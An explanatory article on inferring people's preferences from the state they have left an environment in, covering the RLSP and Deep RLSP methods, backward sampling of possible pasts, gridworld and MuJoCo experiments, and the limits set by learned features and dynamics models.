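# Inferring preferences from states: the limits set by learned features and dynamics models, and what model-based reinforcement learning offers

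## What does it mean to infer preferences from a state?

Preference inference is a part of machine learning that tries to work out what people want, so that a robot or program can act on it. The evidence usually comes from people deliberately demonstrating a task, comparing two outcomes or rating a result. A smaller line of research, which began in 2019, uses the state in which people have left their surroundings. People arrange rooms, gardens and workshops to suit themselves, so even a single snapshot of such a place contains some evidence of what they wanted.

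*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Alice has been walking around a room for some time, and the shortest way across it goes straight through a fragile vase. If she did not mind breaking the vase, it would probably be broken by now, and if she wanted it broken, it certainly would be. The vase is intact, so she has presumably been walking around it, which suggests that she cares about it. The room also has a carpet, which looks the same whether or not Alice likes walking on it, so a robot cannot tell from the carpet whether she does.

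Inferring preferences from a state matters because people leave things out when they give instructions. Alice asks the robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the door will break it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that earns a point for every dish it serves and, in its hurry, may track dirt onto the furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles. People don't think to forbid these things because the room has long been the way they want it. Asking them about everything is also slow. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) notes that one earlier method needed 750 human comparisons to teach a simulated cheetah to run forward. The robot can observe the state of the room without asking Alice anything.

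### The room as a decision problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to act well over many steps. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where Alice is standing, whether the vase is whole, and where the carpet lies. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as step to the left. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. When she follows it for a while, she produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. A *reward* is a number that scores a state (in many textbooks, a state together with an action). The agent aims for a high total reward over the trajectory, even if some steps score badly.

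*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on the theory, defines a *Markov decision process* by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and a discount factor that shrinks rewards the further off they are. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Shah and colleagues use a version with no discount and a fixed number of time steps, the horizon T. They count time from −T to 0, when the robot arrives, so they write the observed state as s0.

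A reward function could in principle be any assignment of scores to states, and that freedom would ruin the inference. A reward of 1 for the room exactly as it stands and 0 for every other arrangement explains the snapshot as well as anything could, and it is no help with the next vase. Researchers therefore restrict the reward. A *feature function* φ turns a state into a list of numbers, such as how many vases are in pieces and whether Alice is standing on the carpet, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

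r(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁ × (broken vases) + θ₂ × (standing on carpet) + …

A reward of this form is *linear in features*. Learning what Alice wants means finding the weights θ, and a strongly negative θ₁ represents a wish to keep vases whole.

People make mistakes, so the inference also needs a model of choice with some room for error. The usual assumption is that Alice is *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

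P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the option),

where β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence from an intact vase can be under this assumption. Suppose the straight path takes Alice four steps and breaks the vase, the detour takes six steps, each step has a reward of −1, and β is 1. If she is indifferent to the vase, the two paths have total rewards of −4 and −6, and she takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. If she cares about the vase, so that breaking it adds a reward of −5, the straight path totals −9 and she takes the detour about 95% of the time. The vase is therefore about eight times as likely to survive one crossing if she cares. After five crossings, it survives with a probability of about 1 in 40,000 if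 she is indifferent and 78% if she cares, a ratio above 30,000. For the carpet, the ratio is 1 however long she walks. The intact vase is thus strong evidence mostly because we believe Alice has crossed the room many times and had a real chance to break it.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from what somebody did and looks for the reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy. The input to the inverse problem is usually a set of demonstrations, each a complete trajectory. In Alice's room, the robot has only the last state of one trajectory and must reconstruct the rest by considering the pasts that could have ended there. Jeon and colleagues include this case in a general scheme that treats every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. A person who leaves the room in state s0 has in effect chosen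 s0 over all the other states, and the choice represents all the trajectories that end in s0. The example Jeon and colleagues give is a row of shoes neatly aligned at an entrance, which somebody must have put in order.

Even with perfect reasoning, a robot can infer from a state only preferences about things people could have changed. Everyone wants oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there, so the robot would not discover that preference, as Shah and colleagues concede. The inferred reward also strongly favours leaving the room as it is, because the method assumes that Alice has already arranged it to her liking. *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah's dissertation on the problem, calls this a "status quo bias". A robot that is supposed to get anything done therefore needs other instructions as well.

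### Learned descriptions and learned simulators

A *model-free* reinforcement learning method adjusts the policy, or its estimates of how good each action is, directly from experience. A *model-based* method first learns the transition probabilities and the reward, then uses them to plan or to practise in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, explains that model-free methods may have to interact with the environment very many times before they find a good policy, which is a serious drawback when real trials are expensive. The case for a model is stronger when inferring preferences from a state, because nobody can rerun Alice's afternoon, so a robot has to simulate it to reason about it step by step.

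In a toy version of the room, a state is a handful of facts, but a camera in a real room produces perhaps a million pixel values, few of which have anything to do with vases. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is one way to shrink such an input. One neural network, the encoder, compresses the image into a few numbers, with some random noise added, and a second, the decoder, reconstructs the image from those numbers. If the reconstruction resembles the original, the numbers must have kept much of what was in the image. This training includes no information about what a vase is or whether anyone cares about vases.

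A learned model works on a compressed description called a *latent state*. This often has to draw on earlier images as well as the current one, because a single image rarely determines the current state. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, an image with a door in it could come from many places in a building.

A *world model* joins an encoder to a forward dynamics model, which predicts how the latent state will change when the agent acts. The model can take its own predictions as input, so it can simulate many steps without any action in the real environment. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, whose dynamics can be run step by step, from implicit ones, which are networks that have learned regularities of the world but have no separate dynamics function. "World model" here means the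 explicit kind, because simulating a past requires a model that can be run.

### The five ingredients

The robot finds the weights by comparing what must have happened before the snapshot with what Alice would do if she had the reward that the robot currently attributes to her. Where the two differ, the robot changes the weights. Deep RLSP ("Deep Reward Learning by Simulating the Past"), the 2021 method that Lindner and Shah describe, needs five components for this. Its 2019 predecessor, RLSP, worked in gridworlds, which are toy environments laid out like a small board game, and most of the components were already available there.

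| Ingredient | What it supplies in Alice's room | In a gridworld | In Deep RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature function | The numbers that the reward weighs, such as broken vases | Written by hand | Learned with a VAE |
| Forward dynamics model | The next state, from the current state and action | Given | Given, as a simulator |
| Backward dynamics model | The previous state, from the current state and the action that led to it | Follows from the rest | Learned from recorded transitions |
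| Policy | What Alice would do next under the current guess at her reward | Computed from reward and dynamics | Trained by reinforcement learning |
| Backward policy | The action Alice has just taken, from the state that resulted | Follows from the rest | Learned from recorded transitions |

A gridworld has so few states that a program can account for every possible past without separate backward models. In a larger environment, the program has to sample likely pasts one step at a time. It uses the backward policy to sample Alice's last action and the backward dynamics model to sample the state she took it from, then repeats both steps until it has covered the horizon. A robot in a real home would also have to learn the forward dynamics or get them from a simulator of that home.

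Lindner and Shah call the backward models "inverse environment dynamics" and "inverse policy". The term "backward" avoids confusion with an *inverse dynamics model*, which usually means a model that predicts the action taken between two given states.

Dynamics matter to this inference because they separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Dust settles on a vase on its own. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that a dusty vase turns up under most reward functions, so the dust is no evidence that Alice likes it. A robot that doesn't know how dust behaves could easily conclude that she does. The robot can't learn this from the snapshot, since one state contains no transitions, so it has to learn the dynamics from other data.

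Running the dynamics backwards takes more than knowing them forwards. By Bayes' rule,

P(previous state | current state, action) ∝ P(current state | previous state, action) × P(previous state | action).

The first factor on the right is the forward dynamics model. The second is how often Alice was in that earlier state when she took that action, which depends on her habits. Suppose the floor is clean and Alice has just wiped it. Wiping would leave the floor clean whether it was dirty or clean before, so which earlier state is more likely depends on whether Alice wipes floors that are already clean. The backward models therefore depend in part on the preferences they are supposed to help uncover.

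### The bottleneck, as the authors saw it in 2021

Lindner and Shah wrote that, to work well, Deep RLSP mainly needs to learn good backward models, of both the dynamics and the policy, and a good feature function. In their experiments on simple jointed robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, a VAE for the features and ordinary supervised learning for the backward models were enough. Supervised learning here means training networks on recorded examples that include the right answers. They thought this approach "unlikely to work for much bigger environments or real-world robotics applications", but they were optimistic that advances in model-based reinforcement learning would apply directly to the problem.

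The 2021 claim combines a diagnosis with a forecast, and the diagnosis could be right even if the forecast is wrong. Model-based reinforcement learning mostly builds models that predict forwards in time, for agents that already have a reward to pursue. Inferring preferences requires models that predict backwards in time, and features that represent the vase before any reward has marked it as important. However, a modern world model includes a compressed state and a dynamics model trained together on raw images, both of which Deep RLSP had to improvise or borrow from a simulator. The following sections test the claim against later work, starting with the gridworld case, where the features and dynamics are known.

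## How does the inference work when the features and dynamics are known?

In a gridworld, a program can be given a list of all the states, the result of every action and a set of hand-written features, so it only has to infer the weights θ. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a simple method that simulates everything Alice might have done under each possible reward function, and keeps the reward functions whose simulated pasts end in the observed state s0. This would take far too long. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the 2019 method of Shah and colleagues, follows the same idea with a manageable amount of computation.

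### Three trips past the vase

An example with invented numbers shows what the inference computes. Suppose Alice has crossed the room three times, and walking through the vase always breaks it. On any one trip, she walks through the vase with probability 0.05 if she cares about it, since she can make mistakes, 0.5 if she is indifferent, and 0.95 if she wants it broken.

On each of three trips, Alice went either through the vase or around it, so there are eight possible pasts. Seven of them include at least one trip through the vase, which would have broken it. The robot sees an intact vase, so Alice must have gone around it every time. The likelihood of the snapshot under each hypothesis is the probability of that past under the hypothesis.

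| What Alice wants | Chance of walking through, per trip | Likelihood of a whole vase | Probability after seeing it whole | Probability after seeing it broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase intact | 0.05 | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 87% | 7% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.5 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 13% | 43% |
| The vase broken | 0.95 | 0.05³ = 0.0001 | 0.01% | 50% |

The last two columns assume the robot's priors are equal, so Bayes' rule divides each likelihood by the sum of the three.

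A broken vase is weaker evidence of Alice's preferences than a whole one. If the vase is broken, Alice is unlikely to care about keeping it whole, but we can barely tell whether she is indifferent or wants it broken, because an indifferent person will probably break it within three trips anyway. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that a state Alice had to work for arises under few reward functions, so seeing it rules out most other reward functions.

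As with the five crossings earlier, more trips strengthen the evidence. After one trip the robot would be 63% sure that Alice cares, and after ten it would be 99.8% sure. A robot that was wrong about whether collisions break vases would misjudge that evidence.

### The likelihood of a snapshot

Alice's real choices are not separate coin tosses. Where she steps now affects what she can do later, so the probability of each step has to come from a policy that looks ahead. Shah and colleagues take this policy from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for learning from demonstrations that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. Three equations define it:

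π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_t+1(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s at time t. It equals the reward of the present state plus the average value of the states that might come next. V is the value of being in s before choosing an action. It is a softened maximum over the actions' values, so the best action contributes most but the others also count. The first equation is then the Boltzmann-rational rule with β set to 1. The program sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards in time.

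A complete past τ is a sequence of states and actions from s₋T to s0. Its probability is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by the chance that Alice chose that action and the chance that the action had that result:

p(τ | θ) = p(s₋T) × Π_t π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

The robot sees only the end of the sequence, so it adds up every past that could have ended there:

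p(s0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all pasts τ that end in s0

In the three-trip example, this sum had eight terms, seven of which were zero. RLSP looks for the weights θ that maximize the sum. Shah and colleagues also tried drawing random samples of θ to estimate the full range of plausible rewards, which would have shown how uncertain the robot should be, but this was slower and noisier, and they did not pursue it. They instead use a single best estimate, with a bell-shaped prior that keeps each weight near zero unless the snapshot is evidence for a different value.

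### Which way to move the weights

The program begins with a guess at θ and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that makes the snapshot more likely. That direction is the gradient of the logarithm of p(s0 | θ), and it has a convenient form. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the program can differentiate the sum term by term and divide by p(s0 | θ). What comes out is

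∇ ln p(s0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | s0, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ).

Each past on the right has its own gradient, the change in θ that would make that past more likely. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning computes this same gradient from a demonstration. RLSP treats every past Alice might have lived through as a demonstration and averages the gradients, weighting each by the probability of its past given the snapshot and the current guess at her reward. The program has to recompute these weights whenever the guess changes.

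For a single past, the gradient is a sum over time steps:

∇ ln p(τ | θ) = Σ_t [ φ(s_t) + E[F_t+1(s′)] − F_t(s_t) ]

F_t(s) gives the features Alice would collect on average from state s until time 0 if she followed the current policy. The first two terms therefore give the features expected after she takes her action, and the last term gives those expected before she chooses it. If her actions led to more of a feature than the current guess predicts, that feature's weight goes up.

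Suppose Alice makes a single trip and chooses between two equally long routes, one of which breaks a vase. Let θ be the weight on broken vases and p the probability, under the current guess, that she breaks it. The vase is whole, so she went around. The expected number of broken vases was p before that choice and is 0 after it, so the gradient is 0 − p = −p. At θ = 0 the two routes are equally attractive, so p is 0.5 and the program lowers the weight quickly. By θ = −3, p has fallen to about 0.05 and the weight changes slowly. (So the Alice who cares, in the table above, has a weight of about −3 on broken vases.) The gradient never reaches zero, so without the prior the weight would keep falling forever.

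The expectation E over next states corrects for chance. Alice doesn't know exactly what will follow when she acts, so the inference should not treat chance outcomes as her choices. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximate gradient that omits this correction, which does no harm when there are many demonstrations and the effects of chance average out. Shah and colleagues could not rely on this averaging with a single trajectory, so they derived the exact gradient.

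### Adding up the pasts without listing them

Dynamic programming makes the sum over pasts feasible. With five actions and twenty time steps, Alice could have chosen about 95 trillion action sequences. But many of these pass through the same state at the same time and have the same possible continuations from there, so dynamic programming does the work only once for each state and time step.

The program first sweeps backwards from time 0 to −T and computes V, Q, the policy and F for every state. Then it sweeps forwards from −T, keeping two running totals for each state. One is p(s_t), the probability that Alice is in that state at that time. The other, G_t(s_t), adds up the gradients of all the partial pasts that lead there, each multiplied by its probability. Writing g_t(s, a) for the bracket in the previous formula, the totals at the next step are

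p(s′) = Σ_s,a p(s) π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

G_t+1(s′) = Σ_s,a P(s′ | s, a) π_t(a | s) [ p(s) g_t(s, a) + G_t(s) ]

At time 0, the program looks up G₀ and p for the observed state s0 and divides them to get the gradient, G₀(s0) / p(s0). In a room with a thousand states, five deterministic actions and twenty time steps, a sweep takes about 100,000 small updates, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

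The sweeps still need a list of all the states, which grows very fast as objects are added. Ten objects that can each be in twenty places make about ten trillion arrangements. Deep RLSP avoids the list by sampling possible pasts, which makes its gradient inexact.

### RLSP in the gridworlds

Because of the status quo bias, a robot that starts in s0 and follows only the inferred reward will usually do nothing. To test the method, Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a second, *specified* reward that left out something Alice wanted, such as a reward for reaching the purple door with no mention of the vase. The robot acted on the sum of the two rewards, with a factor λ setting the balance, and they scored its behaviour by a true reward that was hidden from the robot.

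They compared RLSP with three alternatives that don't try to infer what Alice wants. The first followed only the specified reward. The second added a penalty for any departure from the features of s0. The third used relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018), which penalizes the robot when its actions make other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method, and in the main comparison they gave RLSP Alice's starting point.

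| Gridworld | Specified reward alone | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple picking | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward specified | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
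| Batteries, train left out of the reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

When the vase is on the direct path through the room, any penalty for change is enough to protect it. The toy train is harder because it moves along its track on its own. The robot penalized for changes in features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, which is irrelevant to Alice's preferences.

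In the apples and batteries environments, Alice wants something changed. The specified reward in the orchard is zero everywhere, and the only evidence of a task is that the basket, once empty, now holds two apples. RLSP gave apples in the basket a positive weight, and its robot went on picking. The battery room started with two spare batteries but has only one in the snapshot, and the train, which stops after ten steps without a new battery, is still running. Both penalties count the use of a battery as damage. RLSP inferred that Alice had used the missing battery on purpose, and its robot delivered the other one to the train.

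These results support the central idea, but the evidence is thin. Shah and colleagues designed the rooms to show the method's properties and wrote features that already included the broken vase and the basket. The inferred weights were also less accurate than the robot's behaviour. RLSP gave a small positive weight to carpets because the way to Alice's door usually crosses one. It also inferred that Alice dislikes spare batteries, since disliking batteries and wanting the train to run lead to nearly the same actions. Neither mistake did any harm in these rooms, but the second would in a house where somebody had asked the robot to look after the spare batteries.

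### Where Alice started, and how long she was there

RLSP breaks the far-away vase because it is given Alice's starting position, the bottom left corner. Her shortest route from there to the black door goes nowhere near the vase, which stands on the robot's route to the purple door. The gradient for a single trip was −p, where p was the probability that Alice would break the vase. Here p is close to zero whether she likes vases or not, so the weight hardly changes and the robot doesn't avoid the vase.

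Shah and colleagues then ran RLSP in the same room without specifying where Alice had started, and gave all starting states equal probability. Some of the possible pasts now began at the purple door, from which the shortest route to the black door goes through the vase. Since the vase was whole, Alice must have gone around it in those pasts. Its weight therefore became negative and the robot avoided it, which was better behavior than when RLSP was given Alice's starting state.

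It is debatable whether the original behaviour was a failure. Shah and colleagues count it as one because the robot breaks something that Alice values. Lindner and Shah, who reused the room two years later, write that an algorithm should learn nothing significant about the vase there, since Alice never had much of a chance to break it. As a matter of inference, Lindner and Shah are right. When the start is known, the uniform prior gives better behaviour by crediting Alice with care she never had to take. However, if the robot has no idea where Alice began, the other routes are possible, and the intact vase is evidence that she cares about it.

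The uniform prior made only modest differences elsewhere. In the original room, the weight on broken vases became less negative because Alice had no opportunity to break one in many of the added pasts. The false preference for carpets also disappeared. The inferred value of apples fell, since some might have been in the basket all along. The robots still picked apples and delivered batteries.

The horizon T has to be chosen more carefully. If RLSP assumes that Alice has been around for only a step or two, almost any reward could explain what she did, so the inference is vague. If it assumes she has been around too long, the effect depends on the kind of preference. The robot still learns what to leave alone, because an intact vase is stronger evidence after a longer stay, just as it is after more trips. But inferences about tasks get worse, because somebody who picked only two apples in a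 hundred time steps can't have wanted apples very much. In the battery room, a long horizon makes the snapshot almost inexplicable, because Alice would have had to wait until the 98th step of a hundred before putting the battery in.

Shah and colleagues call RLSP reasonably robust to a wrong horizon, because at worst the robot acted as it would have with the specified reward alone. They add that this may be true only of gridworlds. People in real homes follow long plans, and a robot that sees the end of one may infer a bad reward. RLSP also treats time 0 as the end of Alice's plans, since it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. A robot that arrives while she is baking would have to conclude that she wanted flour on the worktop for its own sake.

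### Sampling the past backwards

Cognitive scientists have studied a closely related problem because people are good at it. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people drawings of a small room with up to three doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped while walking. Participants judged which door the person had come through and which goal the person was heading for. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the predictions of a Bayesian model that reconstructs the walk, compared with 0.49 for a statistical model that used only simple features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal.

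The model used rejection sampling. It picked a door and a goal, simulated a walk between them, and rejected the walk if it missed the crumbs, as most did. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that this takes over 300,000 simulated walks per goal in a seven-by-seven grid, while their own method needs ten.

The program saves work by starting from the observed state. Every walk it needs to consider passes through that state, so it splits each walk there. It simulates the second part forwards to the goal in the usual way and builds the first part backwards, one earlier state at a time. The idea comes from computer graphics, where a program renders a scene by tracing rays of light back from the camera instead of following light out from every lamp, when only some of it would reach the lens.

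Choosing earlier states at random would mostly produce absurd walks, so the program favours states from which a sensible person would have moved to the current one. To keep this preference from distorting the result, it gives each walk an *importance weight*. At every step, it multiplies the weight by the true probability of the move divided by the probability with which it picked the earlier state. If a move has a probability of 0.4 in the model and the program picked that state with a probability of 0.8, the weight halves. Averaged over many samples, the weighted walks give the same likelihood as rejection sampling. After each step, the program chooses at random whether to go further back and corrects the weight for that choice too, so nobody has to fix a horizon in advance.

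Chandra and colleagues say their method improves on RLSP in part by dropping the horizon T, to which they describe RLSP as highly sensitive. The gridworld results support that description for apples and batteries, but it overstates the sensitivity for vases. Their method also allows for a snapshot taken in the middle of a task, so it could handle the flour example.

The factor of 30,000 overstates the advantage, because it compares ten samples with the number that Lopez-Brau and colleagues used, which was more than they needed. Chandra and colleagues measured how far the estimated probabilities of the goals were from a converged answer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the small room with two doors, ten samples gave an error of 0.026 with backward sampling and 0.063 with rejection sampling, which is already quite good. The advantage is much clearer in harder problems. In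 one, a fire alarm interrupted somebody who was spelling a word with letter blocks, and the task is to infer the word from the blocks left on the table. Ten rejection samples gave an error of 0.985, and sometimes even a thousand produced no usable walk. Ten backward samples reduced the error to 0.358, which is still far from converged.

Chandra and colleagues also collected judgements from 200 people for each kind of problem, and the model's answers correlated strongly with theirs. This suggests that the method's inferences match those a sensible visitor would make, which is a reasonable standard for a household robot, although such inferences can still be wrong about what somebody wanted.

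With an exact model, possible pasts can be sampled with little computation even when there are too many states to list. But the program chooses among a short list of goals and has to repeat the calculation for each one, whereas RLSP adjusts a set of continuous weights. The program also needs a way to find the states that could have come before the current one. In a gridworld it can look these up, but for a pole balancing on a moving cart, Chandra and colleagues found the physics hard to run in reverse and trained a neural network to approximate the reverse step.

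### What perfect models leave out

Even with perfect features, a perfect dynamics model and unlimited computing power, the robot would still fail to infer that people want oxygen in the air. This is the extreme version of the far-away vase, because Alice breathes the same air whatever her reward function, so the gradient for that weight is zero. Shah and colleagues add that the atmosphere suits us in spite of human action. If people's habits slightly reduce the oxygen in the air, a robot that calculates exactly might even conclude that they want less of it. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems.

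Inference is also harder when several people share the room. RLSP assumes that one person with one reward produced s0, but Lindner and Shah point out that in any realistic setting many people act at once and limit what the others can do. If one flatmate tidies and another scatters things, the result may be a half-tidy room that neither wants. More elaborate models can handle simple cases. Lopez-Brau and colleagues extended their model to judge from two piles of crumbs whether one person or two had been in the room, and its judgments matched people's fairly well, though less closely than before (a correlation of 0.76). Chandra and colleagues ran their model on a snapshot of a guard chasing a thief through a museum, and it correctly inferred which door was the exit. When the two stood in symmetrical positions, the model could not identify the guard, and more computation would not have helped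 because nothing in the snapshot distinguished guard from thief.

A room can mislead a robot about a person's preferences even when that person lives alone. Lindner and Shah imagine Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The robot's model of the room can be perfect and still leave out Bob's job. A messy room is likely if he doesn't mind the mess, and just as likely if he hates it but gets home at midnight, so the robot can't tell these apart and will tend to pick the simpler explanation. Adding his working hours to the model would help, but the robot would have to learn them from another source. The most it can learn from the mess is that tidying was worth less to Bob than whatever he did instead.

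Bob's room also shows why adding the two rewards together is crude. If he asks the robot to clean, his instruction conflicts with the reward inferred from his mess, and the outcome depends on λ, which nobody has a principled way to set. Shah and colleagues tried using the instruction as a prior for the inference instead, but it made little difference. They also suggest splitting the inferred reward into Alice's task and the conditions she kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases, so that the robot could adopt the conditions and ignore the task. One snapshot of one person gives little basis for such a split. A shared room might help, since people who pursue different tasks but all walk around the vase reveal the conditions they share. If the split isn't possible, the robot could still check whether the inferred reward conflicts with the instruction, and ask Bob if it does.

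## How does Deep RLSP learn the parts that were given before?

Shah and colleagues called known dynamics and hand-written features unrealistic assumptions and were optimistic that later methods could relax them. Deep RLSP relaxes most of these assumptions. Its test environments are simulated machines with a few joints, whose states are continuous numbers such as angles and speeds. Deep RLSP can't list every possible state, so it estimates the gradient from a sample of likely pasts.

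### One round of learning

The program first needs a dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Lindner and Shah mostly filled theirs with random rollouts, in which the machine moved its joints at random while the program recorded what happened. Nobody has to demonstrate or rate anything. The program then works through seven steps.

1. It trains a VAE on the recorded states. The encoder becomes the feature function φ.
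2. It trains the backward dynamics model on the same dataset.
3. It takes its current guess at the weights θ and trains a policy for that reward by reinforcement learning.
4. It runs the policy, records the transitions, and trains the backward policy on them.
5. Starting from s0, it alternates between the backward policy and the backward dynamics model until it has simulated T steps into the past. It does this many times to get a sample of possible pasts.
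6. It goes to the earliest state of each simulated past and runs the current policy forwards from there for T steps.
7. It adds up the features along both sets of trajectories, moves θ in the direction of the difference, and returns to step 3.

The first two steps happen once. The others have to be repeated because each new θ requires a new policy, which requires a new backward policy.

The reinforcement learning in step 3 uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. SAC approximates the same kind of Boltzmann-rational policy that RLSP computes exactly. It estimates the values of actions with neural networks, so it doesn't need a list of states.

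The backward policy learns from an agent that pursues the current guess at Alice's reward. At first this guess is poor, so the pasts inferred from it are poor too, and the method relies on both improving together. Given several snapshots of the same behaviour, the program computes a gradient for each and averages them.

### Comparing two sets of trajectories

The gradient is much simpler than RLSP's, although it comes from the same formula, in which each step of a past contributes φ(s_t) + E[F_t+1(s′)] − F_t(s_t). (F is the total of the features that the current policy would go on to collect.) The simulated machines are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The average E over next states is then just the state that came next, and the middle term at each step cancels the last term at the following step. What remains is

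∇ ln p(τ | θ) = Σ_t φ(s_t) − F₋T(s₋T),

with the sum now running up to and including s0. The first term counts the features in the past, and the second counts the features that the current policy would collect from the same starting state. Averaging over the sampled pasts gives the estimate that Deep RLSP uses:

∇ ln p(s0 | θ) ≈ E_backward[ Σ_t φ(s_t) ] − E_forward[ Σ_t φ(s_t) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature is a robot's forward speed and the horizon is four steps. In the simulated pasts, the robot runs at 5 metres per second, so the feature adds up to 20. Under the current policy, the robot starts from the same earlier states but runs at only 1 metre per second, which adds up to 4. The difference is +16, so the program raises the weight on speed and retrains the policy, which makes the robot run faster. Once the robot reaches 5 metres per second under the policy, the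 totals are equal and the weight stops changing. The reward then needs no correction, because an agent optimizing the reward defined by θ would produce the same feature totals as the simulated pasts.

The same subtraction also captures events that didn't happen. If no vase breaks in the simulated pasts, but the current policy would break one with probability p, the difference for broken vases is −p. The exact method computes the same value for a single trip past the vase.

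However, agreement between the two sets doesn't guarantee that the pasts are right. Suppose the backward models reconstruct a past in which Alice stood next to the vase for the whole horizon. A policy of standing still reproduces this past perfectly, so the gradient is zero and the robot learns nothing about vases. RLSP can rule out such a past if it is given a starting state in which Alice is somewhere else. Deep RLSP loses that information because it trains its backward models on trajectories from many starting points.

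This failure did not occur in the Deep RLSP experiments, and if it does occur, a heuristic can restore some information about the starting state. But the experiments were not a hard test, because a robot in mid-stride can't have been standing still a moment earlier. A harder test would be a quiet room, where the most obvious past is one in which nothing happened.

### The help that the method needed

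Lindner and Shah relied on a simulator for the forward dynamics, and an attempt to replace it with a learned model failed. The simulator supplies every next state, both while the policy trains and when the program runs the policy forwards from the simulated pasts. Those forward runs have to start from a past state that the program has only simulated. This is easy in a simulator, but a household robot can't return the kitchen to how it might have looked ten minutes ago.

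Deep RLSP also uses the simulator to correct the backward models' mistakes. SAC trains the policy on transitions stored in a replay buffer, which starts with the initial dataset and grows as the program adds its simulated trajectories, including the backward ones. The policy therefore gets some training on states close to s0, which it might not reach on its own. But a backward model can easily produce an impossible transition, in which the action would not really have led to the next state. Before storing a transition, the program therefore sets the simulator to the earlier state, carries out the action, and records the actual next state in place of the predicted one. This relabelling keeps impossible transitions out of the policy's training, but it doesn't correct the simulated past, which may still pass through states that Alice would never have been in.

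Errors also grow as the backward models take their own predictions as input, so the program starts with a horizon of one step and slowly lengthens it to ten. Short trajectories are easier to match, and by the time the trajectories get longer, the reward and policy are already roughly right. This gradual increase was crucial for performance.

Changing T partway through would make little sense in RLSP, where T is the time that Alice has spent in the room. In Deep RLSP, T is only how far back the program looks, so nobody has to know when she arrived. However, the period it covers is very short. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the reference page for one of the test environments, a time step lasts 0.05 seconds by default, so ten steps cover half a second of a 50-second episode. That may be enough to reconstruct a stride, but the evidence from Alice's vase came from the many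 times she had walked past it, which would take much longer.

In the inverted pendulum environment, a cart has to move left and right to balance a pole. When the cart moves at random, the pole falls almost at once, so the backward dynamics model can't learn what a balanced pole looks like from random rollouts. For this environment only, the dataset also included rollouts from an expert policy that balances the pole. The data didn't label the expert's behaviour as desirable, but Deep RLSP was no longer learning only from random movement and a snapshot.

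The same difficulty would arise outside the simulator. Lindner and Shah give the example of a visitor who sees an elaborate house of cards and knows not to knock it down because somebody must have worked hard on it. A robot that had learned its dynamics from random movements would never have seen a house of cards being built, so it would have little basis for judging how much work that takes.

### Running, hopping and balancing

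The first test of Deep RLSP was whether it could match its predecessor, exact RLSP, in the gridworlds. It used the gridworlds' hand-written features, because nothing in a VAE's training would lead it to single out a location that happens to contain the right door. With these features, Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour from one state in every gridworld where exact RLSP does, so sampling past trajectories lost nothing that mattered in these small environments.

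The main tests used three machines in MuJoCo: the pendulum, the half-cheetah and the hopper. The half-cheetah is a two-dimensional robot with a front leg and a back leg, and the hopper has a single leg. In each test, an SAC policy trained on the true reward stood in for Alice. Deep RLSP received 1, 10 or 50 states sampled from that policy's behaviour and inferred a reward from them. SAC then trained a new policy on the inferred reward, for many more steps than is practical within Deep RLSP's own loop. The new policy was scored on the true reward, which Deep RLSP was not given.

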